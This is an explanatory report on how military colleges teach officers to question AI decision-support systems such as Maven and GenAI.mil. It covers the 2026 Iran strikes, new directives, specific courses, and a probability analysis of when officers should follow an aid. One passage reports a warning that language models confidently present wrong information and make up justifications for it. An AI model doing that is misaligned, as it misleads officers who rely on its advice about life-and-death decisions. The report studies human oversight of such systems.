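# Training military officers to question AI decision-support systems

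## What are AI decision-support systems, and why must officers learn to question them?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations, which a human may accept or reject. This distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Armed forces use decision-support systems to sort intelligence, propose targets, move supplies and draft plans. An officer's power to reject a recommendation is of little use unless the officer can tell good advice from bad. Professional military education (PME), the schooling officers receive over their careers, is partly responsible for teaching them to do so.

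### The stages of an officer's education

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024) divides officer schooling in the United States into five formal levels, from one for people who are not yet officers to one for generals and admirals. Three kinds of school mark the main steps between the levels.

A cadet academy, such as the Army's at West Point, turns civilians into junior officers. Cadets study leadership, ethics, history and the organisation of the armed forces. Their first decisions after graduation are tactical, such as where a platoon should take cover or whether a vehicle on the road is a threat. A staff college takes officers in mid-career, usually majors, and prepares them to conduct operations and campaigns. Many of them later work on a commander's staff, which draws up several courses of action (alternative plans) and recommends one. A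 war college takes lieutenant colonels and colonels and prepares them to develop military strategy and advise the people who set it.

Officers of different ranks are likely to receive AI advice in different forms. A lieutenant may get a label on a drone image, a major may get a draft plan, and a colonel may get a one-page summary of reports that nobody on the staff has read in full.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Professional Military Education Policy*, an older draft of the same rules, separates training, which prepares people for specific tasks, from education, which forms habits of mind such as critical reflection and comfort with ambiguity. Military schools do both. A lieutenant who learns how to call up a list of detected vehicles is being trained, while learning to ask why one vehicle is on the list and what is missing from it is closer to education.

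### Classifiers and language models

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support to the 1970s, when systems relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now mostly train models on large amounts of data, and the models pick up patterns that no programmer wrote as rules. An officer therefore cannot always look up the rule behind a recommendation.

The two kinds of model that matter most are classifiers and large language models (LLMs). A classifier labels an image, radar return or intercepted signal as, for example, a tank, truck or fishing boat. Its task is narrow, and testers can measure its accuracy by showing it images whose content they already know and counting the mistakes. An LLM learns from large amounts of text and produces answers piece by piece, as chatbots do. It can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Its mistakes are harder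 to count because there is no single correct plan to compare a draft with. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it.

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another, and that people should stop debating "AI" in general. Officers likewise need different questions for different systems. An officer using a classifier might sensibly ask whether its training images included the current terrain, season and type of camouflage. An officer reading a language model's summary would want to know which document a sentence came from and what the summary left out.

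Staffs already use language models for planning work. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps produced a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, according to congressional testimony cited in Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). Such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. During the 2026 war with Iran, the command that moves American troops and cargo built a tool that summarized the previous 24 hours for its commander in about 15 seconds. That summary had previously taken four to five people hours to produce, an official said in an interview relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). Both accounts report time saved, but neither includes a measure of the quality of the order or the summaries.

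### From a sensor to an order

The best-known military system that combines both kinds of model is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have software sort through drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The fullest public account of how it works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A reader can use that account to follow a single recommendation, such as one about a truck that a drone films under some trees.

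The drone video enters Maven alongside satellite images, radar and other intelligence. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version data from 179 sources in 2024. A computer-vision model finds the truck and draws a yellow box around it with a label, perhaps "missile launcher". As the first check, a human analyst confirms or corrects the label.

Even if the system labels the truck correctly, the truck may not be a lawful or worthwhile target. Someone must also check what else is at the site, who is nearby and how old the records are, which may require information that is not in the video. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment found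 that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. By that account, the site had also been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. However, officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error and not new technology, and Klare treats AI's role as unclear. Whether a person or an AI system put the school on the list, the most likely safeguard was a person comparing the map with recent information.

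Next, Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The third check is to ask what other factors should count, such as another mission that needs the same aircraft. A language model may also have contributed by this stage. A former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS said that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. This advice is much more interpretive than marking a truck on an image, and an officer has to trace it back to the reports it is based on.

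The responsible officer then approves or rejects the strike, and a user can send the order and watch the result on the same screen. Klare adds that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so a mistake in a damage report can carry over into the next list unless somebody catches it.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. That was slow, but several people saw the data, and some of them may have noticed errors they hadn't been asked to look for. When the work is done on a single screen, people have to check for those errors deliberately.

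### How widely armed forces use these systems

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, use Maven. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that the number has since reached roughly 80,000.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest known test. CSIS writes that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April.

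Maven's contribution to this is less certain. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited AI tools with reducing work that took hours or days to seconds, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Accounts also conflict on whether AI chose targets. *Washington Post* sources, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven, running with Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that specialists develop target lists "independent of AI" and that AI helps with the timing of strikes. The public record does not settle the question. In either account, officers were acting on machine recommendations too quickly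 to spend much time on each one.

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots, which opened in December 2025. Michael said that 80,000 people were using AI that month and 1.5 million "every day" by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The daily figure looks imprecise, since the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, counted just over 1.6 million people who had used the portal at all in its first six months. Use has kept growing, and in September the portal had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

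Most of this is office work on unclassified networks, and officials do not intend the portal for combat, but many officers will form their habits with language models there. In June, when Michael cited 1.5 million users, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list.

### What the Pentagon and the White House have ordered

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) declared that the armed forces would become an "AI-first" force. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven leading projects, including GenAI.mil and a network of AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment",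 meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. The Navy has since adopted the same judgement about speed, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also calls for faster adoption, but demands that systems be reliable and controllable. Commanders remain accountable for ensuring that AI use respects the constitution and civil liberties. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop and implement an AI curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. A memorandum on military education followed in November.

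Because of the 30-day rule, a student taught the weak points of one model in September may graduate to a unit that has since replaced that model several times.

### Relying too much, too little, or about right

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two ways people misuse machine advice. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which an officer follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a launcher. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which an officer fails to act on a threat visible in the video because the software raised no alert.

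Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake: rejecting automated advice that is good enough to accept. It gets less attention, partly because today's AI errors tend to look plausible, which leads people to trust AI too much, but it can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

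The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following a system's advice to the degree that its reliability in the case at hand justifies, rather than treating all advice with the same moderate suspicion. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time over open desert and 60% of the time over snow-covered forest. A well-calibrated officer relies on it heavily in the desert and asks for a second source in the forest. To do so, the officer must know something about both the tool and the terrain, and have enough time to apply that knowledge.

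### The dilemma for military colleges

Stanley argues for teaching with AI. He told a conference in September that working the way the department always has is "the most risky course of action", Defense One reported. The volume of data supports his view. The technology chief of one commercial satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Graduates who cannot use such tools will be slower than colleagues and opponents who can. They will still encounter the software at their first posting, where they will discover its faults while making real decisions.

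The opposite worry is that graduates will be unable to work without AI. Officers need to know what a good plan looks like to recognize a bad one, and they have traditionally learned this by writing plans and having instructors criticize them. If a model writes the plans, officers may never develop this skill. Researchers call this deskilling, a term that covers both losing an ability and failing to acquire it. Officers without the skill can still click "approve", but Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval of targets could become "a mere formality". Officers may also lose access to the tools if an enemy jams the link or a supplier falls out with the government. After such a dispute in 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, although Maven's language functions had run on it.

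The two sides disagree about whether officers learn to check AI by practicing with it or without it, though few on either side want officers to avoid AI entirely or to obey it. Because the staff college year is short, a major may have to choose between spending an afternoon looking for flaws in a course of action that a model drafted in ten minutes and spending it writing one unaided. Looking for flaws in the model's draft is practice for the job as it now exists, but it is only worthwhile if officers have the knowledge that comes from writing their own.

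## What are military colleges told to teach about AI, and what do they teach?

Governments partly decide what staff colleges teach about AI. They have promised one another that they will train the people who use military AI, and in 2026 both the White House and the Pentagon ordered more teaching about it. American colleges now offer everything from two-day workshops to an academic minor. Most of this teaching is about how to use AI, and some also covers how AI fails, but the colleges have published almost nothing on whether students get better at catching its errors.

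### International commitments

In February 2023 the United States presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague. By late November, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Under provision G, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make judgements that fit the situation and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision therefore applies to a colonel who approves a target list without ever opening the software that produced it.

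The declaration covers much more than weapons. In a commentary with the same title, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems, intelligence tools and payroll software. Steene worked on the declaration at the Pentagon, but Jenks, a legal adviser to the Army, was not involved in it.

The description of automation bias covers following wrong advice, but it less clearly covers failing to act when no alert sounds. The declaration also has no provision on algorithm aversion. A college could therefore teach only suspicion of AI and still claim to be countering automation bias, although such a course would fit badly with the aim of making judgements that suit the situation.

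Steene and Jenks also write that understanding a system's capabilities and limitations will reduce the risk of automation bias. This psychological claim may not hold under pressure. An officer can know that a classifier does badly in snow and still approve its output when tired and with forty more targets waiting.

Provision H, which calls for military AI to have explicit, well-defined uses, raises a different difficulty for teachers. Steene and Jenks warn that vaguer uses make unintended results more likely. An instructor can list the main limitations of a classifier that labels vehicles. But a general chatbot, such as those on GenAI.mil, has different weaknesses depending on whether it is summarising a report, translating an intercept or drafting a plan, so its users need to learn how to look for limitations that nobody has listed.

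The declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no minimum training hours and requires no test. The endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate. A government can keep that promise without publishing a syllabus or an exam result, which makes it hard to compare what officers in different countries learn.

A United Nations process might eventually produce something firmer, though for lethal autonomous weapons rather than decision-support systems. A group of government experts has spent years discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's provisional draft of 18 December 2025, says that states should train operators and the responsible chain of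 command to understand what the autonomous functions can and cannot do "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". States should also provide understandable interfaces, test systems in realistic simulations and take measures against automation bias.

The reference to circumstances is useful because how much an officer should rely on a system depends on the case. But the UN draft covers only autonomous weapons. Its definition excludes cases where Maven recommends a strike and an officer approves it. The draft therefore leaves out most of the officers with the greatest need to learn to question recommendations.

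The experts' final text was weaker in some respects. All 128 states in the treaty agreed on a non-binding document on 5 September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for diluting it. The removed references it lists include predictability, reliability, explainability (whether a person can find out why a system chose a target) and traceability (whether a person can follow its output back to the data), but not training or automation bias. Even so, training and explainability depend on each other. Teaching an officer to ask why a system has marked a building achieves little if the system cannot supply an answer.

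Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee. Any training duty from this process is therefore likely to be years away.

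### The November 2026 memorandum

American colleges have more immediate orders. *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (Parry, 2026) reports on Hegseth's memorandum of 9 November 2026, *Reforming Professional Military Education to Forge Warfighters and Secure Victory*. The memorandum applies to war and staff colleges, including the Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth. Bloomberg's *Hegseth Orders Senior Military Schools to Focus on ‘Victory’* says it covers institutions for mid-career and senior officers, which leaves out the cadet academies.

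Most of the 33 directives in the eight-page memorandum are not about AI. Hegseth's main complaint is that the colleges have drifted away from preparing officers to win wars and towards academic theory and ideology. dpa-AFX's *Secretary Of War Orders Sweeping Reforms Of US Military Education* (2026) lists four measures: teaching posts for officers fresh from command, compulsory wargames and exams, three-year contracts for new civilian teachers, and closer supervision from the Pentagon. More detailed accounts of the memorandum also mention AI.

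The department will set common AI competencies and educational objectives for war-college graduates, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pete Hegseth Orders Professional Military Education Reforms*. Of the memorandum's provisions, this one could matter most for teaching officers to question AI. One competency might be using a language model to draft a staff estimate, which a college could meet with a lesson on writing good prompts. Another might be finding the claim in an AI-drafted estimate that no source supports, which would require students to practise on drafts that contain errors. The published accounts of the memorandum do not specify which kind the department has in mind.

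Trump had already been more specific in June, when he ordered an AI curriculum, due by 3 October, that must also cover AI's limitations. The new competencies would be an obvious place to apply the same requirement to war colleges.

Hegseth also ordered secure environments in which colleges can experiment with emerging AI tools, according to *Hegseth orders military education overhaul targeting ‘ideological distractions’* in The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet. These environments could help instructors teach how AI fails. Students cannot paste a classified plan into a public chatbot, so without a closed system they have to practise on invented or harmless material. In a secure environment, an instructor could use realistic intelligence and try to make the model go wrong without affecting a real operation.

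The Joint Chiefs of Staff are to create a new course, PME 1.5, to fill the gap between staff college and war college. It will be nonresident, so officers will not move to a college to take it. ExecutiveGov lists four subjects: the distribution of forces around the world, the design of campaigns that combine land, sea, air, space and cyber operations, supply under enemy attack, and "algorithmic warfare", which broadly means using software and data to find targets and speed up decisions. Officers must complete PME 1.5 before they can attend a war college in residence, so it should reach many who would never choose an AI elective. It is unclear how much of the course will deal with algorithms, or how much of that will deal with their mistakes.

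Changes to grading may influence teaching more than any of the provisions that mention AI, since students tend to study what counts towards their marks. From the 2027–28 academic year, most of a student's grade must come from individually assessed exercises, written work and exams, with less weight on seminar participation. A standard final wargame or comprehensive exam will also count heavily. In the speech launching the reforms, Hegseth said that AI-assisted wargames would replace long theses, according to RedState's *Hegseth to Unveil 33 New Directives to Overhaul America's Military War Colleges* (2026). If examiners score how officers handle the AI's advice, colleges will have a strong reason to teach that skill. If examiners score only who wins, an officer who accepts a bad recommendation and gets lucky could receive a better mark than one who spots the flaw.

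Robert Rubel, a professor emeritus of the Naval War College who once directed its wargaming, welcomes some of this. In *The Hegseth Grenade*, he argues that the college's curriculum structure is more than fifty years old and that only an order from above could change it. But he wants wargames to explore ideas, and objects to using them to weed out officers under pressure. His objection is about wargaming in general, but it also applies to AI, because a student whose promotion may depend on a game has little incentive to try an unfamiliar tool in an unusual way to find out where it fails.

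The memorandum also requires case studies of recent operational and ethical failures, including questions about legal authority. The strike on the school in Minab would fit, and students could use it to practise separating what investigators have established, such as the outdated map, from what is still disputed, such as how much AI contributed.

The first reports on curriculum changes are due within 90 days, by 7 February 2027. Colleges have 180 days to develop the standard assessments. The last deadlines, at 270 days, fall in early August, shortly before the academic year in which AI teaching is due to expand. By then Hegseth may no longer be in office to enforce them. He faces an impeachment effort, and Bloomberg notes that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to investigate his leadership. A successor could keep the AI provisions and drop the more political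 ones, but could just as easily let both lapse.

### Why American documents now say "Super Intelligence"

The newest American course materials will contain few references to "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump issued an executive order that replaced the term with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", across the executive branch. According to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, the Navy's version covers instructional materials and wargame documents and bars personnel from using the old words in any official capacity. Civilian departments have made the same change. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, describe a State Department cable that extends it to emails, speeches and job titles.

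The legal definition did not change with the name. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. In Navy usage, "Super Intelligence" therefore includes even a simple classifier that confuses trucks with launchers, though elsewhere the term usually means a machine that far surpasses human thinking. Instructors now have to teach students to doubt a tool whose official name suggests that its judgment is better than theirs. A fairly simple experiment could test whether the name makes students more trusting, by giving two groups the same advice under different labels.

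The Navy does not require anyone to rewrite historical archives or existing contracts, and federal statutes still use the old term, "artificial intelligence." Students will see both terms and should treat "SI-assisted" and "AI-assisted" as synonyms.

### Building AI agents at Fort Leavenworth

AI Basics, a new elective at the Army's staff college, is one of the most fully documented courses. It lasts 48 hours, and 130 students took it in its first year. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) reports that nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. They included chaplains, medical officers and military police as well as intelligence and signals officers.

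In the first part of the course, students learn how language models work, including how developers build and train them, how the models take in data, and what tokens are (the small pieces of text a model processes). In the second, they build an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task, to address a problem in the unit they are about to join. Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda, a student from Zambia, built an agent called Vanguard to help soldiers understand doctrine. Major Andrew Fletcher built one for civil affairs teams, which collect more data than they can easily analyse and share.

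Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, who helped create the course, introduced it by asking students how many of them knew how their rifles worked. "AI is just another weapon system," he said. Soldiers learn to take a rifle apart and deal with a malfunction, and the course applies the same approach to AI. The comparison is a good argument for teaching officers how AI works, but AI malfunctions can be harder to notice. A soldier usually notices when a rifle jams, whereas a paragraph of doctrine invented by a language model looks just like the accurate ones around it, so an officer who knows how to fix the error may still miss it.

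Students may well learn something about AI mistakes by building agents, because a first version often gives strange answers and the builder has to work out why. An instructor could easily test this by putting fifty doctrine questions with known answers to Vanguard, counting the errors and asking its builder to explain them. Hauck, who works in the college's public affairs office, describes the finished agents and the students' presentations to classmates, and reports that the instructors thought everyone met the learning objectives. She does not mention an error rate for any agent, or an exercise in which students had to find AI mistakes.

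The omission matters because students take the agents with them when they leave. Fletcher took his to the 96th Civil Affairs Battalion. The instructors hope that graduates will spread the skill of building such tools across the Army. Soldiers who have not taken the course will then receive advice from software that a major wrote during an elective, and they may assume that someone has tested it.

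Fletcher also said that because of the course, he now considers how to arrange new data so that AI can use it. This habit probably helps people who build software, but an officer also has to notice information that the software can't process, such as a local leader's hesitation in a meeting. If staffs collect mainly what their agents can process, the agents' advice will seem more complete than it is.

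The college plans to move some early lessons from the elective into the common core, which all its students take, and expects nearly three times as many students to leave with AI skills next year. Officers from allied and partner countries take the course alongside Americans. Simukonda said that it helped students from different armies start thinking about AI in a similar way and so work together. Taking the same course will probably also give them the same blind spots about AI.

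### Deciding whether to use AI at all

Faculty from the Army War College teach a shorter course, AI 201, that spends less time on tools. It lasts two days and follows an introductory course. In February 2026 they taught it to soldiers and civilian staff of the Pennsylvania Army National Guard, as Smith (2026) describes in *AI education enhances workforce productivity*. The course is therefore an example of war-college faculty teaching the wider force, and is weaker evidence of what the college's own colonels study.

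The course covers seven skill areas, which the teachers present as ways of questioning a task. Smith explains one of them, delegation, in which students break a task into parts and ask which parts AI can handle, which a person should do, and where AI should come into the process, "if at all". A staff officer preparing a briefing might let a model sort 200 reports by subject but personally read the ten most important. Delegation prevents some errors by keeping AI away from work it does badly, but officers still need the separate skill of checking the work AI does.

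Kelly Ihme, the assistant professor who leads the course, said that almost nobody else was teaching this kind of material. She also urged students to make a habit of using AI. That habit can conflict with deliberate delegation, because officers who at first ask whether a model should do a task may, within a few months, use the chatbot without asking.

One student, Sergeant Major Michael Donalski, concluded that people need to know how to do a task themselves before AI can help them with it. His view supports those who want officers to write plans unaided first, but it is one experienced soldier's opinion, and Smith reports no test of students' abilities before or after the two-day class.

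### What cadets study

West Point has the longest sequence of courses. Beginning with the class of 2029, all first-year cadets take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI, according to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In a later core course, CY305, cadets use generative AI in projects about new technology in war. Cadets who are not studying engineering can take three more courses, on programming, data engineering and building AI models. West Point also offers an AI minor that covers neural networks, algorithmic fairness and teamwork between people and machines.

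AI105 includes legal, ethical and security questions, and West Point Magazine (2025) writes that the academy teaches cadets to recognise AI's limitations. The data engineering course, where cadets learn to retrieve and validate data, may best prepare them to question a recommendation. An officer who has cleaned a messy dataset is more likely to ask where a target's coordinates came from and when they were last updated. But that course is optional for most cadets. The description of CY305, a core course, concentrates on creativity, faster work and confidence. More confidence is useful to cadets who would otherwise avoid AI, but it could make those who already trust AI too much even less likely to question it.

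West Point does not report teaching hours or results for these courses. An academy task force is still defining what cadets should know and be able to do with AI by graduation, so there is not yet an agreed standard for judging the courses.

The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, has added four modules on generative AI to its curriculum, also starting with the class of 2029. Some of its teachers are enthusiastic about the technology, and others ban it from their classes because they fear cheating. A cadet who uses AI beyond the limits a professor sets breaks the college's honour code. Cadets may have to work with AI in one class and without it in the next. This could be good practice if the teachers coordinated it, but the rules seem to reflect each teacher's own view.

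### Workshops and pilots at the naval and Marine war colleges

The Naval War College in Newport held two days of workshops in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, incoming students attended talks on subjects including cybersecurity and law, with speakers from the Pentagon's AI office and the military's legal service. The next day was for teachers, with sessions on course design, preparing class discussions, security and wargaming. Koenig (2026) reports in *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses, potential* that the teachers' day was planned as a small gathering but 265 people registered, some of them from other military colleges.

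The size of the faculty day shows the demand among teachers, many of whom are learning about AI at the same time as their students. The college's leaders mainly stressed AI's benefits. Its president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, said that AI can provide "crystal clear battlespace awareness". A student who believes this will find it harder to imagine that the screen leaves something out. The law and cybersecurity talks may have offered some balance, but Koenig does not describe what the speakers said about errors, and students are not graded on a day of talks.

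Instructors at the Marine Corps War College are trying out AI for intelligence work, drafting courses of action and predicting what might happen in wargames. *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* reports that instructors supervise every output. That is sensible for a trial, but if instructors remove the bad answers before the class sees them, students may think the tool is more reliable than it is and will get no practice in rejecting its advice.

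The article relies on interviews with people from technology companies, not with the college's teachers. One interviewee, Chris Becker, a retired rear admiral who sits on the board of a technology company, said that learning how much to trust AI matters as much as having it, which is close to the idea of calibrated reliance. Another, the head of a training company, said that a Navy Department client had halved its course failure rate after modernising its training with AI. That figure comes from the company that sells the product, and it measures whether students passed a course, not whether they could tell good AI advice from bad.

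### What the colleges measure

The accounts of these programmes differ in how much detail they give, but it is possible to compare them on the same points.

| Programme | Length | Students | Main emphasis | Reported assessment | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basics, Fort Leavenworth | 48 hours | 130 staff-college students | How language models work; building agents | A finished agent | Hauck |
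| AI 201, Army War College faculty | 2 days | Pennsylvania Guard soldiers and civilians; number not given | When to give a task to AI | None reported | Smith |
| West Point sequence | Hours not given | All cadets for the core courses | Using and building AI, with ethics and law | No results reported | West Point |
| Naval War College workshops | 1 day for students, 1 for faculty | 265 registered for the faculty day | Uses of AI, security, law, wargaming | None reported | Koenig |
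| Marine Corps War College pilots | Not given | Not given | AI in planning and wargames | None reported for the pilots | *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* |

All five programmes teach or demonstrate uses of AI. Fort Leavenworth and West Point go further into how models work, which should help students understand why models fail, and AI 201 is the clearest about when not to use AI. The accounts describe only one student product, the Leavenworth agent. It shows that a major can build an agent, but not whether the same major would notice when the agent was wrong.

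Colleges may run tests that they do not publish. Public affairs articles are written to attract interest in a course, so an officer writing one has little reason to include exam results. But other colleges need those results to know what to copy or avoid.

The skill is not especially hard to measure. Suppose an instructor gives students 20 AI recommendations, of which five are wrong. A student who rejects all 20 catches every error but also throws out 15 good recommendations, while a student who accepts all 20 scores 75% without catching any errors. The instructor therefore has to count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected recommendations separately, both before and after the course, to see whether the teaching changed anything. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to study the effects of such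 training at West Point, and that cadets there can learn to be more appropriately sceptical of AI.

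## When is it right to follow the machine, and why do people get it wrong?

Whether an officer is "appropriately" sceptical of AI depends on how much scepticism the case deserves. How much it deserves is a question about probabilities, and in simple cases it has an exact answer. Why people depart from that answer is a question for psychology. It helps to keep the two questions separate, because an officer who followed wrong advice may still have reasoned well if the advice was likely to be right.

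### What an officer ought to do

Suppose an officer has to decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and an AI aid gives its own answer. The officer is right with probability p and the aid with probability q. Assume their errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely than usual to be wrong when the aid is wrong.

With only two possible answers, the officer and the aid disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The probability that only the aid is right is q(1 − p), and the probability that only the officer is right is p(1 − q). When they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is therefore:

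q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This is more than one half exactly when q(1 − p) > p(1 − q), which simplifies to q > p. An officer who must pick one of the two answers and knows nothing else about the case should go with whichever source is more accurate on cases of that kind.

Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets correctly identified 77% of aircraft in practice rounds, with clear images and no time limit, which gives a realistic value for p. The table shows how an officer with that accuracy would do on 1,000 aircraft with a good aid and with a poor one.

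| Out of 1,000 aircraft | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 693 | 462 |
| Only the aid right | 207 | 138 |
| Only the officer right | 77 | 308 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 92 |
| Aid right when they disagree | 73% | 31% |
| Both right when they agree | 97% | 83% |

The officer should usually give way to the good aid and overrule the poor one.

Even with the good aid, the officer's own judgement is useful. When the two independently agree, they are right 97% of the time, but when the officer merely copies the aid, their shared answer is right only 90% of the time. An officer who thinks independently but gives way in every disagreement is also right 90% of the time overall, so independent thought does not improve the total by itself. It does identify 284 doubtful aircraft, which an officer who copies the aid cannot do. If a second sensor or a radio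 call could settle those correctly 95% of the time, the number of right answers would rise from 900 to about 963.

In practice, the officer and the aid often make the same errors. If both depend on the same blurred video, they will tend to get the same aircraft wrong. Suppose their accuracy stays at 77% and 90%, but they are both wrong on 60 aircraft instead of 23. They are then right in 92% of the cases where they agree. If the officer gets every aircraft wrong that the aid gets wrong, the figure drops to 89%, slightly below the aid's own accuracy. The rule for disagreements still holds, because each additional shared error removes one case where only the aid is right and one where only the officer is right. But agreement becomes less reassuring. An analyst who had checked the school in Minab against the outdated map, for example, would probably have confirmed the mistake.

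The 73% is also an average over all disagreements, so it can mislead when hostile aircraft are rare. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 aircraft are hostile. The aid will wrongly label 90 of the 900 friendly aircraft as hostile, and the officer will correctly disagree on about 69 of those. The aid will correctly label 90 of the 100 hostile aircraft as hostile, and the officer will wrongly disagree on about 21 of those. So when the aid labels an aircraft hostile and the officer labels it friendly, the aid is right only 23% of the time, even though it is more accurate than the officer overall.

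The right decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. A commander who thinks that shooting down a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as letting a hostile one through should fire only if the chance that it is hostile is above 80%. At 73%, the aid is probably right that the aircraft is hostile, but the commander still should not fire. The two-way model also leaves out waiting or asking for another source, which is often the best choice.

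The hardest part in practice is knowing q. A developer's accuracy figure comes from tests, and CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The officer may therefore have only a rough guess at q.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Errors of commission and errors of omission need different habits to prevent them. A wrong recommendation appears on the screen, where somebody can check it before an officer follows it, but when the software misses something, there is nothing to check. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give an example from the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software did not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, died in the collision. An analyst who opens only the images that the software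 has flagged will likewise miss anything it overlooked in the rest. To catch omissions, the analyst has to look at some of the unflagged images too.

Checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. If an aid is right 98 times out of 100, an officer who checks everything does 100 checks to catch two mistakes. This helps explain why people begin to accept the machine's answer without looking for themselves, even when they have no deadline. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Nobody had to decide those cases within a minute, yet managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

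Users who never see an aid make a mistake stop looking for mistakes, so high accuracy can itself lead to errors. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low.

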